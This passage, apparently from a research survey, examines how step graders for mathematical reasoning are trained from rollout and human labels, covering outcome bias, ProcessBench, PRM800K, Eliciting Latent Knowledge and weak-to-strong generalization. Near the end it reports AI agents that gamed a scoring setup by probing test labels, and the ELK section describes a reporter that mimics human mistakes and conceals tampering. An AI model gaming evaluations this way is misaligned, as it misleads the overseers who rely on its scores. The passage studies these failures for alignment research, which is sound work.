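| Language model | 860k | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264k | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| *Right answers with a wrong step* | | *3.5%* | *18.8%* | *32.2%* | *51.8%* | |

The graders in the top two rows saw the same problems and solutions. For one, mathematics models completed the solutions from each step. For the other, a general language model with 72 billion parameters read the steps and judged them. The human labels differ in almost everything else as well: they cover solutions from another model, to MATH problems only, and there are less than a third as many. The smaller and narrower dataset should have been a handicap, so it can't explain the lead, but better-chosen solutions might.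 ProcessBench may also favor PRM800K slightly, because people labeled both. The cleanest comparison is therefore 40.1 against 46.5, which is a modest difference and runs the other way on GSM8K. (The grader with rollout labels also did best, and the one with human labels worst, at picking right answers from eight candidates.)

These scores don't yet show that the rollout-trained grader overlooks bad reasoning when the final answer is right. On Omni-MATH it located 12.1% of the errors, which is consistent with this, but it also approved only 54.4% of the fully correct solutions, compared with 95.4% for the grader trained on labels from a language model. Overlooking errors would make a grader too lenient, so the labels must also have another flaw that led it to reject nearly half of the correct solutions.

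### Testing only on right answers

To isolate this failure, Zhang and colleagues scored graders only on the 521 ProcessBench solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step. Of these, 7 come from GSM8K, 94 from MATH, 161 from OlympiadBench and 259 from Omni-MATH.

Of two graders trained from the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the one trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s rollout labels found 3.8% of the errors and the one trained on PRM800K's human labels found 38.2%. These figures are averages over the test set's four parts, so the 7 GSM8K solutions count as much as the 259 from Omni-MATH. When all the solutions are pooled, the first grader found about 19 of the 521 errors (3.6%) and the second found about 174 (33.4%).

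A tenfold difference is striking, but it could mean only that one grader is much worse at finding errors of any kind. To check this, one can subtract the right-answer cases from each grader's published totals, which leaves its success rate on flawed solutions with wrong answers. (GSM8K has too few right-answer cases to be worth including.)

| Errors found | Rollout labels, right answer | Rollout labels, wrong answer | Human labels, right answer | Human labels, wrong answer |
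|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.6% | 20.6% | 50.0% | 47.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 4.3% | 8.4% | 31.7% | 37.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 1.2% | 5.4% | 28.2% | 30.6% |

Both explanations are partly right. The grader with rollout labels is poor at finding errors even when the answer is wrong, and two to four times worse when the answer is right. The grader with human labels does about equally well in both cases, so errors behind right answers are apparently not much subtler than other errors. This compares each grader with itself, so differences between the two datasets matter less. The counts are small, though, and the 1.2% on Omni-MATH represents three solutions.

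The pattern also varies between graders. The grader released with *Math-Shepherd*, which uses an older base model, found 12.8% of the errors behind right answers on MATH and 19.0% of those behind wrong answers. On Omni-MATH, the gap disappears, with 14.7% and 14.0% found. But this grader rejected 27% of the fully correct Omni-MATH solutions, compared with 5% for the retrained version, and a grader that flags steps more often will catch more errors by chance. Every publicly available grader in the test, apart from the testing team's own final models, missed most errors behind right answers. This includes EurusPRM, an implicit step grader of the kind that Yuan and colleagues proposed, whose two versions found 23.5% and 27.4% of these errors.

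### Why difficulty matters

Problem difficulty helps reconcile the hopeful result with the discouraging one. Uesato and colleagues used only GSM8K, where the rollout-trained grader of Zhang and colleagues also did well, with a better F1 than the grader trained on human labels. On harder problems, its score falls as right answers with wrong steps become more common.

Training on final answers can teach a network to check steps if checking steps is a good way to predict the final answer. ProcessBench gives a rough idea of how well this works, because about half of its solutions have right answers and experts marked an error in every solution with a wrong answer. A grader that perfectly identified which solutions contain a wrong step, and predicted a wrong answer for each of them, would mispredict 7 of the 400 GSM8K solutions (under 2%) and 259 of the 1,000 Omni-MATH solutions (26%). On the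 easy GSM8K problems, outcome labels are therefore nearly as good as labels from someone who checked each solution for errors. On the hard Omni-MATH problems, training on outcomes penalizes a perfect checker of steps about a quarter of the time, so a network can lower its training error by learning to let some wrong steps pass.

Zheng and colleagues found the rise in wrong steps in every model that wrote solutions for the benchmark, so it does not come from only a few weak ones. The fall in F1 is hard to interpret, however, because difficulty also affects the training labels. On hard problems the completers often fail even after a correct step, and the resulting labels teach a grader to reject correct steps. That would explain the correct Omni-MATH solutions that the rollout-trained grader rejected.

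### What denoising repairs

Researchers usually call every disagreement between a rollout label and whether the step is correct "noise". Some disagreements come from the completer, which may fail after a correct step or repair a wrong one. A stronger completer fails less often but repairs more. A harmless wrong step, like the claim that there are 2 days in a day, gets a good label through outcome bias alone, even if the completer neither fails nor repairs anything. More continuations only confirm that the success rate is high.

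Continuations that fail after a correct step seem to cause much of the harm to trained graders. Zhang and colleagues required more of the eight continuations to succeed before counting a step as correct. Each increase made the trained graders worse on ProcessBench, presumably because the stricter rule labeled more correct steps as wrong, even though it should also have caught more of the wrong steps that completers only sometimes repair.

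Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) reduce these errors in *SCAN* without using a stronger model to judge the steps. They first measure how often the completer solves each problem from the beginning, which they call its self-confidence. They keep only problems that the completer usually solves, because labels that place the first error too early cluster on problems with low self-confidence. They also divide a step's success rate by the self-confidence and cap the result at 1. If the completer solves a problem half the time and four of eight continuations succeed after a step, the step gets 1 instead of 0.5, since it has not reduced the chance of success. They apply these adjusted labels only near the first step from which every continuation fails, because rollouts often place the error a step or two late. Earlier steps keep the ordinary hard label.

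On ProcessBench, where the true error positions are known, this lowered the share of wrong labels from 51.8% to 29.4% for one completer and from 56.2% to 19.1% for another. A grader trained on 101,000 samples from a completer with only 1.5 billion parameters reached an average F1 of 56.8. Adding samples from two larger models raised it to 59.1, compared with 56.5 for a grader trained on human labels. Those last two averages are similar, but on Omni-MATH the grader without human labels located more of the errors (37.8% against 29.8%) and approved fewer of the correct solutions (53.1% against 86.3%). TIPS, a method that a later section discusses, gets far better results from outcome labels.

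The method leaves outcome bias unchanged. To save computation, Ding and colleagues run no continuations on solutions with right answers. They take these solutions from problems where self-confidence is high and label every step correct. They acknowledge that wrong steps in these solutions go undetected and that labels from rollouts alone are therefore not enough to ensure sound reasoning. Choosing easier problems makes such steps rarer, for the same reason that outcome labels work well on GSM8K, but it leaves out the problems where they are common.

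A small check of error types is consistent with the idea that outcome-trained graders miss bad reasoning that reaches the right answer. The grader caught 15 of 20 calculation mistakes, 10 of 20 conceptual misunderstandings and 9 of 20 errors in logic. Calculation mistakes are more likely than unjustified inferences to change the answer, but they may also be easier to spot.

Xie and colleagues go further by having a language model read the continuations and discount those that reach the right answer by correcting the step being graded. Training on the corrected labels raised a grader's average F1 on ProcessBench from 30.4 to 44.3. In one of their examples, a solution treats 481 as prime, though it is 13 × 37. The grader trained on ordinary rollout labels gave this step 88.9 out of 100, and the one trained on corrected labels gave it 42.6.

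The grader then revises its own training labels. Wherever its score for a step differs from the label by more than a threshold, the score replaces the label, and training starts again. Three rounds, with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, raised the F1 to 57.4. This works if most labels are right and the wrong ones follow no pattern, because the network learns the general rule before it memorizes the wrong labels.

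The first of these repairs misses harmless wrong steps, and the second may miss them too. If no continuation ever corrects the line about 2 days in a day, the language model has no correction to find, so the label stays positive. If nearly all such lines have positive labels, the grader learns to approve them as part of its general rule, and its revisions will keep the labels positive. Revision could help only if the grader had already learned to check steps from other examples and applied that to these. The experiment on GSM8K suggests this is possible when such steps are rare.

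The repair that worked best on errors in right-answer solutions uses a model that judges the steps directly. Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if the rollouts and the 72-billion-parameter language model agreed on where the first error was, which left about 40% of the data in their comparison. If the language model finds a mistake in a right-answer solution and the rollouts find none, the filter discards the solution, so the grader is not trained to approve that mistake. A 7-billion-parameter grader trained on a larger set filtered this way found 53.9% of the errors in right-answer solutions, averaged over the four parts. It did as well on these errors as on those in wrong-answer solutions on MATH and Omni-MATH, but still found fewer of them on OlympiadBench (48.4% against 58.0%).

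## Are human step labels free of outcome information?

The main attraction of human step labels is that a person can reject a false step, such as the claim that there are 2 days in a day, whether or not the solution ends in the right answer. But the people who made the main sets of labels usually knew the right answer when labeling, and researchers often used final answers to decide which solutions to show them. Outcome information can enter through the labels themselves, the choice of solutions to label, or the grader's initial weights. How much harm it can do depends on how it enters.

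### How people made the labels

Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to find the first major mistake in each solution. Steps before the mistake counted as correct, and the mistaken step and all later ones counted as incorrect. Only 21 of 91 candidates qualified as annotators, which required labeling at least three of four sample solutions correctly. A second person labeled the same solutions for a fifth of the data, and the team discarded the work of four annotators who agreed with others less than 75% of the time. Removing this work and some ambiguous problems eliminated about 20% of the data and left 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions to 530 problems.

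*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) introduced the much larger PRM800K, an OpenAI dataset of about 800,000 usable labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 MATH problems. A model fine-tuned from GPT-4 wrote all the solutions. Annotators marked a step neutral if it was correct, reasonable and easy to verify, positive if it also made progress towards the solution, and negative otherwise. In the first phase, which supplied about 5% of the labels, they chose among alternative next steps and could write their own. Many of these solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that sounded reasonable but led nowhere. In the second phase, annotators read finished solutions and stopped at the first negative step. To qualify, annotators had to match the researchers' labels on at least 75% of 30 test questions, and the researchers mixed more test questions into the later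 work.

Zheng and colleagues labelled the solutions in ProcessBench to test graders. A language model first divided every solution into steps of similar size, because some of the models that wrote the solutions started a new paragraph for every line and others rarely did. Experts who had passed an examination then looked for the earliest step with an error in mathematics, logic or concepts, or with a gap in the justification serious enough to affect the solution. This was hard even for experts, and on Omni-MATH the first three agreed on 80.1% of the solutions that were finally labelled correct, but on only 47.8% of those finally labelled as containing an error.

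The table sorts the visible routes for outcome information by what they affect.

| | The marks | The choice of solutions | The starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K labels (2022) | Annotators saw a reference solution, and the definition of a mistake mentions reaching the correct solution | Only problems for which the model's most common answer was wrong | An outcome grader |
| PRM800K (2023) | Annotators saw the right final answer | Mostly convincing solutions with wrong final answers | A language model trained to predict text |
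| ProcessBench (2024) | Annotators saw reference solutions and answers | Equal numbers of right and wrong final answers | None, since it is a test set |

### What annotators knew

An annotator who knows that the final answer is wrong also knows that there is a mistake somewhere, and can keep reading until they find it. When the answer is right, the annotator has less reason to check again and may miss a mistake that didn't change the answer. Human labels would then err in the same direction as outcome labels, though presumably far less often.

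Agreement between annotators is consistent with this picture but does not prove it. On their training data, Uesato and colleagues found that pairs of annotators named the same first mistake 92% of the time. Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.915. These figures slightly overstate agreement, because the team had used the same solutions to weed out annotators who disagreed. For the evaluation, annotators read only solutions with right final answers and judged whether each was sound throughout. They agreed on 87%, but κ was only 0.34. Mistakes were rare, and this κ implies that two people marking at random, at the same rates, would have agreed on about 80%. Uesato and colleagues attribute the difference to the mistakes, which are often clear-cut when the final answer is wrong and subtler when it is right. Less careful reading would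 produce the same numbers. Under either explanation, human marks are less reliable on solutions with right final answers, where outcome labels also miss mistakes.

Annotators who know the answer can still catch such mistakes. In one evaluation problem, a boat takes on two liters of water for every ten feet. The model wrote that this was 0.2 liters for every ten feet, calculated a total of 1.6 liters and then gave 16, the right answer. An annotator marked the step with the 0.2. (Of the five flawed solutions that the team printed as a random sample, another had only a blank line where the annotator saw an error.)

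Measuring how knowing the answer affects step labels would take two sets of labels for the same solutions, one from people who had seen the answer and one from people who had not. Neither Uesato and colleagues nor Lightman and colleagues collected both. Hiding the answer might reduce the outcome information in the labels, but it might also lead annotators to make more mistakes. Lightman and colleagues withheld reference solutions to avoid biasing annotators towards one method, but they showed the final answer because it sometimes helps annotators clear up their own misunderstandings. When the ProcessBench experts hesitated without reference answers, they worked more slowly and the quality of their work fell.

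Outcome information can also enter human step labels through the labeling instructions. Uesato and colleagues defined a major mistake as a step where "the information expressed is incorrect", or after which nobody could reach the correct solution without undoing the step. The second condition resembles a hard rollout label from a completer that never makes a mistake. It refers to the outcome, but because the two conditions are joined by "or", it can only add to the steps that fail. Tyrion's second line fails because it is false, even though the right answer can still be reached after it.

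The second half also lets labelers reject steps that state nothing false. In another GSM8K problem, a bird flies 300 miles south, 36 miles north and 110 miles south, and the question is how far apart its two homes are. Suppose a solution says "Next, add the three distances." This plan states nothing false, but it has to be undone because the 36 miles must be subtracted. Rejecting it seems right on any view of good reasoning, so rejecting steps on this ground does little harm.

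PRM800K's requirement that a positive step make progress also means that labelers have to consider the solution ahead. This had little effect on the scores, because Lightman and colleagues counted neutral steps as positive when they scored solutions. Counting them as negative lowered the share of problems solved only from 78.2% to 77.4%.

Zheng and colleagues also used final answers to overrule the experts in ProcessBench. They dropped the few solutions, mostly to Olympiad-level problems, in which the experts found no mistake but the final answer did not match the reference answer. Either the experts had missed a mistake or the reference answer was wrong, and the mismatch alone does not show which.

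A rater may also judge a step by the result they expect from it, as Uesato and colleagues note.

### Which solutions people labeled

In the second phase of PRM800K, researchers sampled many solutions to each problem and ranked them with their current step grader. They sent annotators the highest-ranked solutions with wrong final answers, then retrained the grader on the new labels. They did this for ten rounds. A highly ranked solution with a wrong answer contains at least one step that the grader overrated, so human labels on it are especially informative.

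One solution that fooled the finished grader illustrates what "convincing" means. Alice and Bob each have five balls in the same five colors. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. The solution counts 5 × 6 = 30 possible exchanges but only 5 that restore the bags, one for each color, which gives 1/6. But Bob has two balls of the color Alice gave him, and returning either one restores the bags, so the answer is 1/3.

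Because of this selection, only 13.2% of the solutions labeled in the second phase were correct to the end, compared with 85.1% in the first. The selection does not change the mark a given step deserves, but it changes which mistakes the grader learns from. A solution like Tyrion's, which has the right final answer, would almost never have reached an annotator in the second phase, however highly the grader rated it, because the process looked for flaws the grader had missed in solutions with wrong answers.

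Selecting examples by outcome can also bias a grader's guesses. Suppose the grader cannot check a certain kind of step, and half of these steps are wrong. If the wrong ones usually lead to wrong answers and the sound ones seldom do, most of the examples that reach annotators will be wrong, and the grader will learn to reject all steps of that kind. Lightman and colleagues found that their finished grader leaned slightly towards approving steps, so this effect was either small or outweighed by something else. The shortage of examples like Tyrion's also did no obvious harm, since a later grader trained on PRM800K found errors in solutions with right answers about as often as it found other errors.

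The reason to accept these risks was data efficiency. In a smaller experiment with an AI model in place of the annotators, Lightman and colleagues estimated that labeling mostly convincing wrong-answer solutions was 2.6 times as data-efficient as labeling solutions chosen at random. They also used final answers to prepare the model that wrote the solutions, teaching it the step-by-step format with examples that all reached the right answer. This affected what kind of solution there was to label, but probably not much, since the training was a single pass meant only to teach the format.

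Uesato and colleagues used outcomes to choose problems, but not to choose among solutions. They took three solutions to each problem on which their model's most common answer was wrong, so the set still includes both right and wrong answers. When most attempts at a problem fail, a right answer may more often be lucky. If so, this selection would give annotators more lucky solutions like Tyrion's to mark.

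A ProcessBench score depends on how the test solutions were selected. Zheng and colleagues chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers, 200 of each for GSM8K and 500 of each for the other three parts. A stronger policy gives fewer wrong answers, so in a natural sample of its solutions, a larger share of the errors would probably occur in solutions that reach the right answer. A grader that misses those errors would then do worse on that sample than its ProcessBench score suggests.

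### Where training starts

Uesato and colleagues started their step grader from a copy of their outcome grader, which had been trained on 96 solutions to each of about 7,000 problems, more than 400 times as many solutions as annotators had marked. They then trained the copy on the human labels at a twentieth of the earlier learning rate, so each update changed the weights much less. Anything the outcome grader had learned could remain in the step grader unless the human labels contradicted it.

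The small difference between the two graders in choosing among the same policy's solutions therefore measures what a small number of human labels add to outcome training. A grader trained on human labels alone might have done better or, with so few labels, much worse.

Lightman and colleagues started from a version of GPT-4 trained only to predict text, then trained it further on about 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical material. A third of this was what they call "critiques grading data", which may have included judgments of final answers. The starting weights show no other sign of outcome training.

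### An early comparison with outcome labels

The 2023 experiments of Lightman and colleagues used models that are now several generations old, but their design still shows how hard it is to isolate the source of the labels. A fixed model wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, and each grader picked the solution it rated highest. The step grader, trained on PRM800K, picked a right answer for 78.2% of the problems. An outcome grader did slightly better than taking the most common answer, and the step grader's lead grew with the number of solutions. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the outcome grader got slightly worse with more solutions, because the larger pool contained more wrong solutions that it rated highly. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the step grader got 72.9% right and the outcome grader 63.8%.

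The outcome grader trained on 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem. This set was about ten times the size of PRM800K and did not overlap with it. The step grader trained on PRM800K, which consisted mostly of wrong-answer solutions that its earlier versions had rated highly. Any of these differences might have contributed to the result. Adding PRM800K's solutions to the training data did not improve the outcome grader.

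For a cleaner test, Lightman and colleagues moved to models pretrained with about 200 times less computation and let the large step grader stand in for the annotators. They trained small graders on identical solutions, up to 200 per problem, with three kinds of label:

- a label for each step from the large grader, up to the first step it rejected
- one label for the whole solution from the large grader, positive only if it accepted every step
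- one label for the whole solution from checking the final answer.

Step labels did best at every amount of data, and the large grader's whole-solution labels did better than labels from checking the final answer. The large grader produced both the step labels and the whole-solution labels, which differ only in whether they give the position of the mistake, so the gap between them measures the value of knowing where a solution went wrong. The whole-solution labels and the final-answer labels have the same format but judge solutions differently. Lightman and colleagues attribute the gap between those two to solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning, which the large grader can reject but a final-answer check accepts.

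Human judgment entered this experiment only through the large grader, which had learned from annotators who knew the final answers and from solutions that researchers had selected by final answer. The design therefore separates step labels from whole-solution labels well, but it cannot show how human labels would perform without outcome information, because it included no such labels. Success was also measured by the share of correct final answers, and nobody trained a policy on the scores, so the results do not show whether such a policy would reason more soundly.

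Lightman and colleagues also offer a way to reconcile their finding with that of Uesato and colleagues, who saw little difference in final answers between step and outcome supervision. A few step labels give results similar to those from many outcome labels, and a larger number of step labels gives better results.

### Proofs without a final answer

When the task is to prove a statement, the problem already gives the conclusion, so a bad proof can end with it as easily as a good one. Checking the last line is therefore useless for labeling steps or choosing what to label. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected step labels in this setting for *Hard2Verify*. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write proof-style solutions to 80 problems from recent competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. The final set has 200 solutions with 1,860 steps, and 78.5% of the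 solutions answer open-ended questions. The team removed solutions with badly divided steps or garbled output, but did not select by whether the result was right.

Annotators still saw the official solution, with a warning that other approaches might be equally valid. For a proof, the solution reveals a method rather than a result. Seeing it might bias annotators against an unfamiliar argument, but it gives them no reason to excuse a flawed one for reaching the right conclusion. Annotators could also use language models for help, so some marks may reflect another AI model's judgment.

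Annotators mark a step wrong if it depends on an earlier error, even when its own logic is valid. After "1 + 1 = 3", for example, a step that adds 5 and gets 8 is also wrong. A step that cites a theorem is wrong if the theorem's conditions do not hold. Under these rules, errors in earlier steps affect the marks of later ones, whereas a rollout label uses information from the end to mark earlier steps. However, if the proof as a whole leaves out a case, no single line is at fault, so annotators mark the last step wrong, and that mark reflects a verdict on the whole proof.

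Labels of this kind take a lot of skilled labor. Pandit and colleagues employed 52 annotators, 35 of whom had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. Grading a solution took 90 minutes on average, and reviewing it took another 63. The whole set took over 500 hours, or about 16 minutes per step. At that rate, a set the size of PRM800K would take more than 200,000 hours.

Graders that do well on problems with final answers did much worse on *Hard2Verify*. A 72-billion-parameter step grader from the Qwen team had an F1 of 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on the same task in *Hard2Verify*, where GPT-5, prompted to find the first error, got 69.7. The weaker models failed mainly by approving almost every step. The missing final answers may be part of the reason, but the problems were also harder, and stronger models had written the solutions, which makes mistakes harder to spot.

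Newer sets extend this to more advanced mathematics. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents one set built from 350 olympiad problems in algebra and number theory and another built from 200 university-level problems in six fields. Experts verified the first errors in both. The paper defines the first error as the earliest step that makes the proof mathematically unreliable. Under that definition, a step can fail only because of its effect on the argument, regardless of whether a correct solution is still reachable.

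## Can a grader judge better than the people who labeled its data?

A grader can sometimes judge better than the people who labeled its data. Training rewards it for matching their labels, including the mistaken ones, but some of those mistakes average out.

To state the ceiling exactly, imagine a very large crowd of people with the same skills and instructions as the actual labelers, and let $q(x)$ be the share of them who would mark step $x$ correct. If the grader gives the step a probability $g$ of being correct, its expected loss under the usual training objective is

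$$-q(x)\log g-(1-q(x))\log(1-g).$$

The expected training loss is smallest when the grader's score $g$ equals $q(x)$, the share of the crowd that would approve step $x$. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the grader therefore learns $q(x)$. If it passes every step that scores above 0.5, it reproduces the crowd's majority verdict. Its accuracy is limited to that of the majority verdict, which can be well above any one labeler's.

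Suppose each of three labelers errs on 10% of steps, independently of the others. Their majority is wrong when at least two of them err, which happens on $3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 2.8\%$ of steps. Now suppose each labeler still errs on 10% of steps, but 4% of all steps contain a kind of gap that everyone misses, and only the remaining errors are independent.

| Labelers per step | Majority wrong, all errors independent | Majority wrong, 4% of steps fool everyone |
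|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 4.2% |
| Very many | near 0 | 4% |

Scattered mistakes average out across similar steps, though shared ones don't, so a grader can get much of this benefit from a single label per step, as it can with noisy rollout labels.

Agreement between labelers doesn't show which column of the table applies. Disagreement about a step exposes individual slips, because one of the labelers must be wrong, but labelers who all make the same mistake will agree perfectly.

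A grader has less room to judge better than its labelers when a trainer uses the grader's raw score instead of a pass or fail. Lightman and colleagues score a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct. A false step that 40% of labelers would approve gets 0.4 instead of 0, and a policy can raise that number by making the step more convincing.

### What the model knows and what a labeler would say

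Real training data are limited, so the grader need not end up at $q(x)$. It also starts as a language model that may already know more mathematics than its labelers, and training might bring that knowledge out. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why labels alone can't guarantee that it will.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of it predicts what the vault's camera will show after a complicated series of actions. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond and feed the camera a false picture, and to predict that picture correctly, the model has to represent the tampering internally. The designers add a *reporter*, a part of the model that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it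 will also answer honestly about scenes where people can't be sure.

Two different reporters would pass this training. The *direct translator* puts what the model has computed into human terms. If the model represents what is at every point in space, for example, the translator would search those points for the diamond and report "in the vault" or "in the robber's pack". The *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from the video and the actions. The two give the same answers and have the same training loss wherever people judge correctly, but the simulator has the lower loss wherever people are wrong, because it reproduces their mistakes.

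The same problem arises for a step that no labeler can follow. Suppose a proof swaps the order of two infinite sums. The swap is valid only under a condition that fails here, and detecting the failure requires an estimate that none of the labelers could work out. They know that such swaps are usually valid, so they mark the step correct. If the grader's base model has learned enough analysis to detect the error, a grader that uses this ability will reject the step and incur a training loss, while one that predicts the labelers' verdict will approve it and incur almost none.

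Trainers can leave out steps that labelers admit they cannot judge. Lightman and colleagues dropped labels where the labeler could not complete the task. This and the removal of quality-control labels reduced PRM800K from about 1.09 million labels to 800,000. Leaving such steps out keeps them from favoring the simulator, but the remaining labels fit both kinds of grader equally well. It also doesn't remove the swapped sums, because those labelers thought they understood the step.

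The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes one proposal for ruling out the simulator, which was to reward reporters whose answers are hard to predict or sensitive to the model's internal state. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state as a random seed to pick among the situations a person would consider possible. Its answers vary with the model's state but reveal nothing about it. A step grader's verdicts on doubtful steps could likewise vary without depending on whether the steps are right.

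Christiano and colleagues were looking for training methods with no plausible way to fail, so they needed only to show that the simulator could emerge. They consider it unclear which reporter training would find, and think direct translation might be the most natural way to answer, since the model already represents what is happening in the scene. The argument also assumes that the model has the relevant information to translate. If the grader's base model can't follow the swapped sums either, better training on the labels won't help.

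### Strong students and weak teachers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested at OpenAI whether a model can outgrow flawed labels. They trained a small model, the teacher, on true labels and had it label new examples, mistakes included. Then they trained a much larger model, the student, on the teacher's labels. To find out what the student could have achieved, they also trained a copy of it on true labels. The result is the share of the gap that the student recovered:

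$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{teacher}}{\text{student trained on true labels}-\text{teacher}}.$$

In one experiment on images, the teacher classified 56.6% correctly. A student trained on the teacher's labels classified 64.2% correctly, and the same student trained on true labels classified 74.9% correctly. The student trained on the teacher's labels therefore closed $7.6/18.3$, or about 42%, of the gap between the teacher and the student trained on true labels.

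Almost every student did better than its teacher, but the margin depended on the task. Across 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% of the gap when they were only a little larger than their teachers, but almost none of it with the smallest teachers. Students did worst at reward modeling, where a model learns to predict which of several chatbot replies people prefer. They usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Reward modeling is the most similar of the three tasks to training a step grader, so the larger figures are a poor guide to how much a grader might recover.

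Burns and colleagues also tested how the type of error matters, using simple classifiers on a set of science questions. When the teacher used only some of the features available to the student, the student could copy the teacher exactly and barely improved on it. When they instead trained the student on true labels, flipping some at random until the labels were no more accurate than that teacher's, the student became much more accurate than its labels. Finally, they added random errors to the labels of a teacher that the student could copy. The student repeated few of the random errors but kept the teacher's own, the same pattern as in the right-hand column of the table.

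In the main experiments, too, students copied some of their teachers' mistakes, since they agreed with the teacher more often than the teacher was right. When the student was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before it had seen all the data once. The formula for $q(x)$ implies that, given unlimited data, a student trained this way should copy its teacher perfectly and recover none of the performance gap. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns against training a student for too long on weak labels. It proves that, under certain assumptions, the student beats its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. This result depends heavily on the assumptions, since a student can disagree with its teacher and be wrong.

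Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones. Burns and colleagues used this tendency by adding a term to the training objective that strengthens the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the label. For the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical share recovered on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. Reward modeling improved less. Extra training on the conversation text, without preference labels, added roughly 10 to 20 percentage points.

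A grader may be less likely to outperform its labelers when they are humans rather than small models. A language model has had little practice predicting the mistakes of smaller models, but its training text is full of human reasoning, including human mistakes. Burns and colleagues therefore warn that future models may copy human errors more easily than their student models copied their teachers' errors. They also measured only accuracy and did not train a policy on the students' scores.

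Restricting the labels to easy cases gave mixed results. Models trained on the true solutions to easy chess puzzles did well on puzzles overall, but on hard ones they did about as well as without any training, or slightly worse. On the language questions, large models trained on easy examples often did well across the whole test set. A step grader trained only on steps that people can judge might learn to judge harder ones, but the chess results are a reason not to rely on this.

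### Later attempts to pass the ceiling

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), the model labels its own training data. A search program looks for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others, and subtracts a penalty for contradictions:

$$U=\alpha\sum_i \log P(y_i\mid x_i,\text{the other labeled examples})-(\text{number of contradictions}).$$

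The program starts from a few random labels, adds or changes one at a time, and mostly keeps changes that raise the score. The score penalizes contradictions, such as labeling two different answers to the same problem correct. Without this penalty, the program could score well by giving every example the same label. The researchers then train the model on the resulting labels.

On whole solutions to GSM8K problems, where the reference judgments covered the steps as well as the answer, this method worked as well as training on the true labels. It also matched true labels on a task that people do badly, telling which of two blog posts a man wrote and which a woman wrote. Human annotators were right on 60% of test pairs and the model on 80%. The true labels came from the bloggers' own reports, so the model did outperform the annotators. Examples labeled by people did not bring out the same ability,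 which is unsurprising given that only 53.8% of those labels were right. So a model can judge better than people, but this one did so by learning from its own labels instead of theirs.

The method can find only concepts that are already prominent in the model. When the researchers secretly preferred poems that mention the sun, the model did no better than chance at predicting which poem they liked. For a grader to work, "this step is valid" must be more prominent in the model than "this step looks convincing". In a larger trial, an assistant trained on a reward model built this way did as well on average as one trained with human labels, but worse on mathematics and coding.

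Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that earlier tests were too easy. They built datasets in which some other feature stands out more than truth, one label is much more common than the other, or some examples have no answer that the model can determine. They tried methods that use labels for easy examples and methods that use no labels, and none worked reliably on any of these datasets. Combining methods only partly helped. Data for step graders can easily have all three problems. PRM800K, for example, has imbalanced labels, since annotators judged 73.1% of the steps correct.

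Wen, Qiu and colleagues report a much higher figure in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They used a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with 4 billion to judge which of two chatbot replies is better. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap. Nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days. One of the agents' methods, which recovered 78%, estimates how likely the teacher is to be wrong on each example and corrects the label where the student's own judgment is more reliable.

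The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see a score, based on the true labels, for how much of the gap they had recovered. Some worked out individual test labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the Claude developer Anthropic's summary of the same project, reports that the researchers detected and disqualified entries that had gamed the setup. It also reports that the best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding, neither of which the agents had used to develop it. But a trial on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, brought no significant improvement. A developer who wants a grader to judge steps that no person can follow has no true labels to guide such a search, and would have to trust a method that worked elsewhere.

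### Helping labelers with critiques

Another approach is to raise the limit on the grader by helping the labelers. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* notes that people may need help from models to find errors when a task is at or beyond expert level. An AI model can write a critique that names a suspected error for the labeler to check. Amplification and debate are more elaborate forms of this help. For the swapped sums, the critique might give the condition for a valid swap and an estimate showing that the condition fails. Checking an estimate is often much easier than finding one, so a labeler who would have approved the step could now reject it.

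Critiques can also make labels worse, because some of the errors they report don't exist. Suppose unaided labelers judge 1,000 steps and their only mistakes are 50 gaps they miss. A critic points out 40 of those gaps but also reports faults in 100 sound steps. If the labelers believe every critique, they will miss 10 gaps and reject 100 sound steps, so the number of wrong labels rises from 50 to 110. If they accept the 40 real faults and reject 90 of the 100 false ones, it falls to 20.

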